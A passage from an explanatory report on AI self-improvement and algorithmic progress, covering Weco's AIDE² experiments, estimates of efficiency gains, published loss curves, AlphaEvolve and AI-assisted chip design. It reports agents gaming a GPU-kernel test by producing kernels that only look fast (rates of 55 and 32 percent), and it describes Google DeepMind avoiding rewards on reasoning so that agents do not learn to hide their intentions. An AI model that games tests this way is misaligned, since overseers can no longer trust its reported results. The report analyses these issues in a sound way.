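In all these experiments, people chose the agent, and the agent improved something other than itself. Recursion requires the improved system to be better at making the next improvement. The most direct test so far comes from AIDE², a system that Weco AI announced in July 2026. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) called it the first real evidence of self-improving AI. The fullest account is *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), whose authors all work at Weco. The company has a commercial interest in the result. According to AI Engineer, it offers its AIDE research agent to engineers and raised $8 million in 2025.

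AIDE² improves an agent's harness, the code that controls what the agent tries next and what information its language model sees. The model does not change. One agent proposes a new version of a second agent's harness, and the second agent works on a fixed set of tasks with a fixed budget. The tasks include training small models, writing algorithms for contest problems and improving other agents. The system keeps the new version if its average score on data the second agent never sees is higher than the best so far.

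Over eight days, the first agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system kept seven. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for the agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two other runs kept two and four rewrites. Improvements in the main run showed no sign of accelerating. Two of the seven came in the first six attempts, and the other five took another 79.

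Some of the changes are easy to understand. The original agent always built on its best solution so far, while the final agent switches between five strategies. It also gives the model a short summary instead of the full history, which made prompts 7 to 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for experiments. Another change repaired a bug in one task's scoring program, so the repair may explain some of the rise in the average score.

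A rising score on the tasks used for selection could be luck or overfitting. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench, programming contests | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench, average percentile in machine-learning contests | 67.8 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
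| FML-Bench, improvement to research code | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2, gain in forecasting skill | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

The final agent beat the starting agent on all four, so the gains were not just overfitting. The comparison with two years of human work is less impressive. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the differences from the engineers' agent are about the size of the measurement error. On ALE-Bench, even the starting agent scored slightly higher than the engineers' agent. WeatherBench 2 consists of one task that each agent attempted three times.

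The final agent also cheated less on a separate test with GPU kernels. Cheating here meant producing kernels that looked fast in isolation but did not speed up a real training program as much as they should. The rate fell from 55 to 32 percent. The engineers' agent cheated at a rate of 39 percent, or three more of the 38 test cases than the final agent.

In the eight-day run, the engineers' agent wrote every proposal, and the improved agent never took over that job. Srikanth and colleagues tested this handover separately. The best agent from the first 50 steps wrote the proposals in three 50-step runs, and the engineers' agent wrote them in three more. All six runs began with the same agent to improve. The average final scores were 0.780 with the improved agent writing proposals and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. Runs with the improved agent got close to their final score after about 20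 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied too much to show a real difference. The researchers called the result inconclusive and said a better test would cost too much. They did not try the final agent in this role or test the resulting agents on the four outside benchmarks.

AIDE² shows that an agent can improve another agent's harness, but not that the improved agent is better at making further improvements, the "recursive gain" that a self-improvement loop needs. Performing tasks well and improving agents may be different skills. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, point out that earlier self-improving systems assumed that agents with higher benchmark scores would produce better successors. Their system instead rates an agent by how well its descendants perform.

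In *Dream-RSI*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that records every attempt in a search and uses the records to check how different search strategies would have done, without rerunning the experiments. The best strategy then guides the next round. Compared with a search whose strategy never changed, the improved strategies matched its results with about half as many attempts on two kernel problems and found kernels 1.4x and 2.1x faster on two others. This is clearer evidence that a system can learn to search better, but the agent that rewrites the strategies stays the same. In *HyperAgents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that such fixed, hand-designed improvement procedures limit how fast a system can improve.

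### Why cheap experiments help and what they leave out

These experiments are possible mainly because each run takes little compute. The two agents in Prime Intellect's May experiment used about 14,000 GPU-hours for 10,000 runs, or about 1.4 GPU-hours each. An agent can therefore test an idea instead of predicting whether it will work, and repeat the test when the result is close. Companies also try new ideas on small models first, so this kind of search is part of frontier research.

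The final test is a large training run. A three-month run on 5,888 H100s can do about 70 million times as much computation as an 80-second run on eight. A company can't repeat such a large run eight times to check that a 1 percent gain is real. Deciding which small-scale results are worth a large run takes judgment, which none of these experiments tests. A long search can also find tricks that work only for one small model and one loss target.

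These experiments also need a goal that a program can score. Anthropic chose an alignment problem for its agents that had a numerical score on a held-out test, and noted that most alignment research has no such measure. Agents in AI4AI-Bench and the speedrun also never had to decide what was worth improving.

Small-scale results can still matter for frontier models. Developers used Muon, which first appeared as the third speedrun record, to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But humans invented Muon, and METR did not rate any of the four records credited to agents as a comparable breakthrough.

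## How much algorithmic gains carry over to later and larger training runs

The Muon optimizer carried over from a contest with a 124-million-parameter model to models thousands of times larger, but it is only one case. To find out how much of a gain usually lasts, researchers compare the compute needed for the same result in different years. Their estimates of the yearly reduction vary from about 2x to 60x, mostly because they measure different things.

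### Four ways to measure past progress

One method is to match an old result with newer techniques and compare the training time or compute needed. Examples include the nanoGPT speedrun and the 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss, which Cunningham and colleagues report. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, made the comparison more systematically. They took one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. At that budget, better data had cut the compute needed to get the same scores on ten fairly easy tests by a factor of 12, and better recipes had cut it by a factor of 3.7.

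Algorithmic progress can be estimated without new training runs by fitting a regression to published results. In 2024, Ho and co-authors collected hundreds of published language models and fitted a scaling law in which newer models need less compute for the same loss. The compute needed halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8x gain per year. The study's total gain of 22,000x from 2012 to 2023 comes to 2.5x a year if spread evenly. Ho told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that a lack of good data can make the model hard to fit. Newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it easy to mistake an effect of size for an effect of time. Parker Whitfill later argued that correcting for this may reduce the 22,000x total about tenfold.

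The third method is ablation, in which researchers remove one innovation from a modern training recipe and measure how much more compute the model then needs to match its earlier performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) used ablation to trace the 22,000x gain to particular innovations.

The last method replaces loss with a benchmark scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho and colleagues, December 2025) uses one to estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) combines benchmark scores with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and draws a line through the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far.

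| Estimate | What newer models had to match | Period | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Scores on easy tests, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.9x, if the two gains multiply |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss, extrapolated to large runs | 2012–2023 | 2.1x |
| Cunningham and colleagues | GPT-2's loss | 2019–2026 | 2.5x |
| Ho and co-authors (2024) | Loss of published models | 2012–2023 | 2.5x to 2.8x |
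| Ho and colleagues (2025) | A combined benchmark scale | Recent years | about 6x |
| MIRI | A combined benchmark score | 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x |

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of estimate matters a great deal, because over seven years 2.5x a year compounds to about 600x and 6x a year to about 280,000x. A forum essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, lists three estimates that agree on roughly 3x to 4x a year, one of them a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Agreement in the middle of the range is reassuring only if the estimates concern the same quantity, and several of the estimates in the table concern different quantities.

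GPT-2's loss reflects only pretraining, whereas a benchmark score also rises when a company improves post-training. The biggest such improvement was the recent switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Arden Berg that this switch was equivalent to about 10x more pretraining compute. If pretraining methods improve 2.5x a year for two years and the switch happens in the same period, the total gain is 2.5 × 2.5 × 10 = 62.5x, or 7.9x a year, although pretraining is improving no faster than before.

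MIRI's 60x figure is higher still because it measures catching up to existing models. A company that matches last year's best model already knows the result is possible, and it may train on a stronger model's answers without counting the compute behind them. A leading company has neither advantage, so the figure is a poor guide to how fast it improves its own methods.

Matching GPT-2 takes little compute today, so a rerun also misses most of the benefit of any technique that works best in large runs. Patel and Han's limit of 10¹⁹ FLOP has the same effect.

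### Gains that grow with the training run

Suppose the removable loss falls with compute $C$ as $aC^{-\alpha}$ under an old algorithm and as $bC^{-\alpha'}$ under a new one. To match a run of the new algorithm that uses $C$, the old algorithm needs more compute by the factor

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,\alpha'/\alpha - 1}$$

This is the compute multiplier. If the two exponents are equal, $C$ drops out and the multiplier is the same for every run. If the new exponent is 25 percent larger, the multiplier grows as $C^{0.25}$, so a run with 10,000 times more compute gets a multiplier ten times as large. A researcher who knew that a gain did not depend on scale could measure it with one small experiment. Otherwise, they would have to test it at several scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with a hypothetical algorithm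 worth 2x at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000x at 10²⁵.

Gundlach and colleagues tested five kinds of component in a small Transformer: activation functions (which let a network represent more than straight-line relationships), token-order encoding, normalisation (which keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range), the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser. The schedules made almost no difference. Normalisation and the optimiser helped most, but each gave less than 2x. All the changes together gave 7.9x, including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better datasets and better tokenisers (the programs that split text into tokens) brought the total to about 76x, roughly 1/290 of the 22,000x.

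They then looked for the missing factor in larger runs, training Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million, and a "retro" Transformer that lacked four of the improvements made since 2017. The modern and retro Transformers had nearly the same scaling exponent, so those improvements are worth about the same in a run of any size. The choice of optimiser also seemed to make a constant difference. But loss fell faster with compute for the Transformer than for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

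Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for compute budgets in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers improves efficiency by 352x. Replacing the 2020 scaling law with Chinchilla's balance of parameters and training text gives a further 3.7x, which was calculated from formulas rather than measured in experiments. All other changes give 2.6x. These gains multiply to about 3,360x, or 11.7 doublings of efficiency. The first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 10.4 of those doublings, or 88 percent.

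The 88 percent rests on a long extrapolation. With the usual 20 tokens per parameter, a 29-million-parameter model takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP to train, so the curves have to hold over a further 130,000-fold increase in compute. The multipliers are sensitive to the LSTM's exponent, although the two changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25 percent. The LSTM might also have done better with other settings, since few people have studied how to scale one up. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, and the period they studied ends before reasoning models. Their estimate of the total gain is 6.5 times smaller than that of Ho and co-authors, and better data could account for some of the gap.

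Measured algorithmic progress depends on the baseline, and a long historical trend can continue even when nobody invents a new algorithm. Consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in that each uses more compute than the last. Their algorithmic efficiency grows by 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at 2x.

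Small developers have benefited much less from algorithmic progress than large ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total algorithmic gain of perhaps 20x for a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, which is less than the 32x hardware gain from ten years of Moore's law.

### Davidson's correction for fixed compute

Scale-dependence matters because a self-improvement loop may have to run on a fixed stock of chips. Estimates of the parameter *r* come from years when training runs kept growing, so they may be too high for such a loop.

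Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this point and tries to estimate the size of the error, using an example in which all the numbers are invented. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP. In 2026, it trains a better one with new algorithms and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company uses the scaling curve of its 2025 algorithms to calculate that those algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. The algorithmic gain is therefore 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3x.

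This calculation measures the gain from the new algorithms at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a budget the company would not have had if its compute had not grown. To correct for that, the company can train a model with the 2026 algorithms on the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. This model is weaker, and the old algorithms could match it with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the gain is 2.5x.

Davidson thinks the real correction is about this small because he expects companies to measure algorithmic progress every few months. Once a company has adopted mixture-of-experts models, both the old and the new recipe contain them, so their growing value in larger runs cancels out of the next comparison. Only the growth in compute between two measurements can inflate the result. If training compute grows threefold a year, it grows by a factor of 1.3 in three months. A comparison with a fixed LSTM can be inflated by all the growth in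 compute since 2012.

Even a small correction could decide whether the loop sustains itself. *r* depends on growth rates, so the right comparison is between logarithms, and log 2.5 is 83 percent of log 3. An *r* of 1.2 would fall to 1.0, exactly the threshold. (Without Davidson's rounding of 3.3x to 3x, it would fall to 0.9.)

Davidson was partly responding to two Epoch AI essays, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* and *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The first classifies algorithms as compute-dependent or compute-independent, partly by checking whether they appear only in the largest models. Davidson says both essays suggest that scale-dependence is a reason to doubt a software explosion. He agrees that it is a reason for doubt but disputes how strong a reason. The dispute is hard for outsiders to settle because it depends on how companies calculate their gains,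 and Davidson asks them to publish the corrected figure.

The corrected figure would also have errors. The company chose its 2026 algorithms for a budget of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers who knew they had only 10²⁵ FLOP might have chosen better algorithms for that budget, in which case 2.5x is too low. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that a limit on compute also makes good algorithms harder to find. An architecture that does worse than the alternatives in small runs but better in large ones would look like a failure to researchers who had only enough compute for small runs.

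### How long gains last at each level

A faster kernel is useful only while the chip and model architecture it was written for are still in use. The fastest kernels from Amazon's search, for example, use instructions specific to NVIDIA's B200, and a new architecture can remove the operation that a kernel computes. The idea behind a kernel may remain useful for longer. Developers have used FlashAttention on several generations of chips, but had to rewrite it each time. The same kernel also tends to matter less in a larger run, because exchanging data between chips takes up more of the time.

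Datasets last longer, since a company can use one in every later run on any chip. But gains from choosing better text can shrink as runs grow, whereas the Transformer's gains grew. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens under the Chinchilla rule, so it can train on only the best pages. The filter behind FineWeb-Edu kept 1.3 trillion of 15 trillion tokens. A run that needs 15 trillion would have to repeat those pages more than 11 times or accept worse ones, so Patel and Han's 12x may not apply at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues also warn against extrapolating from small datasets, and note that most older web datasets were within 3x of one another in runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP. But they cite work in which careful pruning of the data made loss fall faster with scale, so the gain from better data does not have to shrink.

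Reinforcement learning tasks lose their value as models improve, but it is less clear whether pretraining text does too. A plain explanation of algebra may help a larger model as much as it helped a small one, or the larger model may need fewer such explanations.

Algorithms can last longest, provided they hold up at scale. The Transformer dates from 2017 and is still in use, but the 2020 scaling law did not hold up. Developers who followed it trained on too little text, which lost them little efficiency within the range where the law had been tested but more and more beyond it. Later work traced the mistake to the use of small models, a parameter count that left out part of each model, and a warm-up phase that was the same length for every run.

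An algorithm can also keep its value while it goes unused. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) considers an agreement among companies not to train models below a certain loss. Researchers would go on finding better algorithms, and the unused gains would accumulate. A rival could steal them, and a company that later broke the agreement could apply them all at once.

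### Gains that overlap or need each other

Gains measured separately can shrink when combined, even on the same chip and at the same run size. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the individual gains and got 21.7x, but the combined recipe achieved only 7.9x. That is 3.0 doublings instead of 4.4, so about a third of the apparent progress was double counting. Agents that report improvements one at a time can overstate their total progress in the same way. Ten separate gains of 5 percent would come to 1.63x if they multiplied fully, but to about 1.39x if a third of the doublings were lost.

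Some innovations depend on others. The Adam optimiser replaced plain gradient descent (SGD) for training Transformers, and researchers long considered SGD worse. A 2025 study found only a very small difference with the right settings, but Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD on batches of more than 128 examples. Large runs need large batches to keep thousands of chips busy, so part of Adam's value comes from making parallel training practical. Normalisation's measured effect on compute is also modest, but it makes training more stable. An ablation on a small model that would have trained successfully anyway doesn't capture the benefit to large runs that would have failed without normalisation.

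### The loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had to infer how fast frontier pretraining was improving. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). All were measured on the same held-out set of OpenAI's own code, so the models could not have seen it in training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If the losses are in natural logarithms, as is normal in research, the drop from 0.99 to 0.76 raises the typical probability a model gives the correct next token from 37 to 47 percent.

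Nearly all the recent improvement in pretraining loss came in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss figures, excluding an internal model, and finds that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss differs little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Over those years, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

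*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that the drop in 2026 could have come from a backlog of human research rather than from AI speeding up algorithm research. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Once it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply those improvements together and then add the compute it had not been able to use. If that is right, the curve shows that the accumulated gains carried over to larger runs, but we can infer little from its slope about how fast people or AI systems were finding new ones.

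The curve may also have the wrong shape. The loss per token depends on how a company divides text into tokens. If predicting a passage costs 1,000 units of loss in total, a tokeniser that splits it into 1,000 tokens gives a loss of 1.0 per token, and one that splits it into 1,250 gives 0.8, although both models predict the passage equally well. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for that. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*), so its raw losses would look too good beside OpenAI's. OpenAI's test set is also small.

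Even a perfect curve would not be enough to measure algorithmic efficiency, because nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this code. Suppose the loss above that minimum falls as $C^{-0.154}$, where $C$ is compute and the exponent comes from the original Chinchilla experiments. A fall in loss from 0.90 to 0.76 then corresponds to a threefold increase in effective compute if the minimum is zero, 16-fold if it is 0.5, and about 2,500-fold if it is 0.7. Much of this increase could come from bigger runs instead of better algorithms.

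Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own curve (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it leaves out reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the figures, in which the AECI is an index of overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
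|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four but scored 12 points below o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. If the AECI has about the same scale as the Epoch Capabilities Index, where tripling effective compute adds 7 points, that gap corresponds to roughly a 30-fold increase in effective compute. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. This is the clearest sign of why progress looks faster when measured by benchmarks than by loss.

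Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and outside estimates were usually too high. A Chinese news report quotes Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, as saying that many were far below that figure (机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026)). At 40 percent utilisation, about 32,500 H100s could do 10²⁶ operations in three months, which is about 3 percent of the million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

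Models can therefore reach the frontier without enormous training runs, which weakens but doesn't remove the worry that algorithmic gains need ever more training compute. An upper limit of 10²⁶ doesn't show how much the runs grew from one model to the next, and it excludes the experiments that produced the algorithms. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Runs this small also make Davidson's test practical, since Anthropic could use a few percent of its chips to train a model with its newest recipe on an older model's compute budget.

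## AI-made improvements in use at AI companies

Loss curves and benchmark scores reflect the work of both people and AI, so they can't show how much AI contributed. But a few companies have described specific improvements that AI made to systems they use. The best-documented ones come from AlphaEvolve, an agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025.

### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve needs a programmer to supply instructions, a first version of the program, and an evaluator that scores each new version, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, a 2026 paper on speeding up encryption code. AlphaEvolve then picks some of the better programs from its database and prompts Gemini, Google's language model, to change them. The fast Gemini Flash produces many ideas, while the stronger Gemini Pro produces fewer but better ones. AlphaEvolve runs each new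 program, scores it with the evaluator, and adds the best correct ones to the database for the next round.

To avoid getting stuck on one design, AlphaEvolve can evolve groups of programs separately or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

AlphaEvolve found a faster kernel for matrix multiplication in Gemini. Large matrices don't fit into a chip's fastest memory, so a kernel has to divide them into pieces, and AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide them. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), this made the kernel 23 percent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. The search took days, compared with weeks for an expert.

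These two figures show how much of the training time the kernel took. A 23 percent speedup removes 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7 percent, of a kernel's running time. If that equals 1 percent of the whole run, the kernel's share $p$ was

$$p = \frac{0.01}{0.187} \approx 0.053$$

or about 5 percent. By Amdahl's law, a perfect kernel that took no time at all could therefore have saved no more than about 5 percent. (The 1 percent is probably rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent.)

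A 1 percent cut in training time saves about 22 hours on a 90-day run. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, they improve by 1 percent every two days. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so the saving reached the system that produced it, but training a model in 1 percent less time doesn't make it better at writing kernels. AlphaEvolve's technical paper called such gains moderate and said that one round of feedback takes months.

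AlphaEvolve also improved Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A poor assignment can leave a machine with idle processors but no free memory, so it can't take any more jobs. AlphaEvolve wrote a simple rule for assigning jobs that recovers on average 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. The rule had been in use for more than a year when Google announced it. People can read and debug it, which made it easier to put into service. The recovered capacity is worth a lot of money, but the gain is one-off, and some of the capacity presumably goes to services such as Search and YouTube instead of AI training.

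The third case is a circuit in a TPU, the AI chip that Google designs for itself. AlphaEvolve edited the code that describes the circuit and removed some unnecessary bits. Google added the change to an upcoming TPU, subject to checks that the circuit still worked correctly. Google published no figure for the benefit, which may be close to zero because, according to the technical paper, software used later in the design process independently found the same saving.

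Google also reported a speedup of up to 32.5 percent for FlashAttention on GPUs, but did not say whether it uses the faster version.

In May 2026, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent of that name as a core component of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool in TPU design. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for deciding which data a cache should discard, a job that had previously taken people months. It also cut the data that Spanner, Google's database, writes per request by 20 percent and helped shrink the storage that software takes up by nearly 9 percent. None of these figures concerns AI training, and the update gave no new figure for Gemini's training time.

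According to the same update, Klarna, a payments company, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That is far more than Google's 1 percent, perhaps because Klarna's code had more room for improvement. The two figures are also hard to compare. Google's comes from a single kernel, while Klarna's model also improved in quality, so more may have changed than the speed of its code. Google has a commercial reason to publish such results, since it began offering AlphaEvolve to selected cloud customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and to all of them in July 2026.

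### Agents in Gemini's development

AlphaEvolve works on problems that people give it, while Google DeepMind's newer agents also choose some of their own experiments. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has led the laboratory since August 2026, described these agents on the company's podcast on 19 November. According to Radar Digital's summary of the interview, *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, agents now control part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models and use it to run experiments. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*, adds that the agents decide which experiments to run and manage the budgets.

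This could matter more than a faster kernel, because research scientists have traditionally decided how to divide scarce experimental compute. But Google has not disclosed how much compute the agents control or which experiments they run. Its description would fit agents that pick learning rates for small test runs as well as agents that test new architectures.

It is also unclear how often people review the agents' work, or whether some experiments need approval. Kavukcuoglu said that, as a safeguard, Google DeepMind does not reward the agents during training for what they write in their reasoning, because such rewards could teach them to hide their intentions. People can then read what an agent plans to do before it acts.

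In a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu attributed Gemini's recent gains and faster releases to recursive self-improvement. He meant the term in its broadest sense, since he had said on the podcast that a full loop without people was still far away. In May, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had used a more modest term, telling Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that the industry was seeing "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers much more productive.

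The release schedule is weak evidence of faster research, because a company can release models more often by offering more versions. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October and late November, but they are partly different products for different uses. *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026) describes Carbon as the model for hard problems that need long reasoning, Hydrogen as the one for quick everyday tasks, and Neon as in between. Google has not said how much of the models' improvement in performance came from automated research.

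### OpenAI's models and their own training

OpenAI has described a more direct case, in which a model worked on its own training. In February 2026, it announced the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Researchers used early versions of the model to monitor and debug its training run, track patterns over the course of training and suggest fixes. Engineers used the model to find bugs in the software around it, including the cause of a caching problem that made the service less efficient.

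Faster debugging can save a lot of compute. A fault that stops a run on 10,000 GPUs for a day wastes 240,000 GPU-hours. If the model helps an engineer find the fault in one day instead of two, it saves that much. OpenAI did not publish a comparison of debugging times with and without the model, so nobody outside the company can tell how much time it saved.

Debugging can only make a run as good as the researchers originally planned, while a better algorithm can make it better than that. But every new run has new faults. If each model finds them faster than the last, the benefit recurs, and researchers can try more ambitious runs that would otherwise have been too hard to keep going. That would be a feedback loop, though a limited one, because faster debugging can save at most the time that a run would have lost to faults.

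### Chip design

AI can also help to design the chips that train later models. The oldest example is Google's AlphaChip, which decides where to put the large blocks of a chip, such as its memories. This task is called floorplanning, and a good floorplan keeps the wires short, which reduces power use and signal delay. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described an agent that places the blocks one at a time, then receives a score based on estimated wire length and crowding, from which it learns by reinforcement learning. They reported that in under six hours it produced floorplans at least as good as those of human experts. Google has used AlphaChip for several generations of its TPU chips.

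Other chip researchers dispute that result. In 2023, Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the method and found that older techniques often did better. One was simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and accepts bad ones less and less often. Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, argued in 2024 that the original paper had used weak comparisons and that outsiders could not reproduce its results. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Kahng's group had not trained the agent on other chips first, had given it much less compute and had stopped its training too early.

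Training on other chips is the most important of these points because AlphaChip is supposed to improve with experience. A test that omits this training doesn't refute the claim. However, outsiders can't run the right test because Google keeps its TPU designs secret. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its engineers find it helpful, but not that it beats the best alternative.

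AlphaChip also forms at most a weak loop. It helps design TPUs, which Google uses to train Gemini, but AlphaChip is a separate, specialised system that does not improve when Gemini does.

OpenAI uses its general models to help design its own chip, so better models could directly improve the next design. It has reported an improvement of up to about 14 percent in power, performance and area, which chip designers trade off against one another. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in October 2025 that the company's human designers would have found the models' changes too, but perhaps a month later.

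Even if the whole 14 percent became extra speed, it would arrive slowly, because engineers still have to verify the design, wait for the factory to make the chips, test the first ones and install the finished ones in servers. Google took 15 months to get its first TPU from the start of design into its data centres, which was unusually fast. OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom had worked together for about 18 months when they announced their project in October 2025. They planned to install the first racks in the second half of 2026, more than two years after they began working together.

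If a new design comes out every two years, a gain of 14 percent per design is less than 7 percent a year. Algorithms that improve 2.5x a year gain 14 percent in under eight weeks. AI could also speed up the design stage, but if design takes 18 months and everything else takes 12, halving the design time only shortens the cycle from 30 months to 21, and the model that helped with the design will be long out of date by the end of it.

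### Who chose the problems and who checked the results

| Improvement | Who chose the problem | What checked the result | Did the gain reach the system that made it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini kernel | People at Google | Automatic tests and timing | Yes, as 1 percent less training time |
| Data-centre scheduling | People at Google | Automatic scoring, then over a year of use | Partly, as extra computing power |
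| TPU circuit | People at Google | Verification of the circuit | Only through later chips, if at all |
| Experiments for the next Gemini | Agents, within undisclosed limits | Undisclosed, though people can read the agents' reasoning | Probably, by an unknown amount |
| Debugging of GPT-5.3-Codex | People at OpenAI | Researchers and the continuing run | Yes, during the same run |
| AlphaChip floorplans | People at Google | Design software and engineers | No, though the chips train other models |
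| OpenAI's chip | People at OpenAI | Chip designers | Through later models, once the chip is in use |

In the cases with the most reliable checks, people chose a narrow problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a 2025 paper on AlphaEvolve's work in mathematics, notes that the user typically provides the evaluator as well. Choosing a problem and deciding how to measure success can be a large part of the work. The experts studied in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions. Google's agents for Gemini take over more of this work, but there is much less public evidence about how well they do it.

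### The selection problem

Companies mostly publish their successes. Suppose a company lets AI work on 100 kernels. Ninety don't improve, nine become 5 percent faster and one becomes 23 percent faster. If the company reports only the last one, outsiders may expect similar gains everywhere, although the average gain is 0.7 percent.

Google tested its AlphaEvolve agent on more than 50 open mathematics problems and reported that it matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in 20 percent. There is no such figure for kernels, circuits or data-centre software, where a success rate would be more informative about self-improvement.

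The cost of the search is also missing. Suppose a company runs ten searches at $200,000 each, and only one succeeds, finding a 1 percent saving on a $100 million training run. That saving is worth $1 million, five times the cost of the successful search. But all ten searches cost $2 million, so the company breaks even only after a second run of that size. Outside experiments show that search costs can matter. In METR's speedrun tests, agents spent more than $10,000 on improvements that a person could have made for about $3,000 at most.

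A fair estimate would also subtract what people would have achieved without AI. If Brockman is right about OpenAI's chip, the models found some changes a month earlier than people would have, which helps only if that month came before the design was final. If no engineer would ever have had time to improve a kernel, AI deserves credit for the whole gain for as long as the kernel stays in use.

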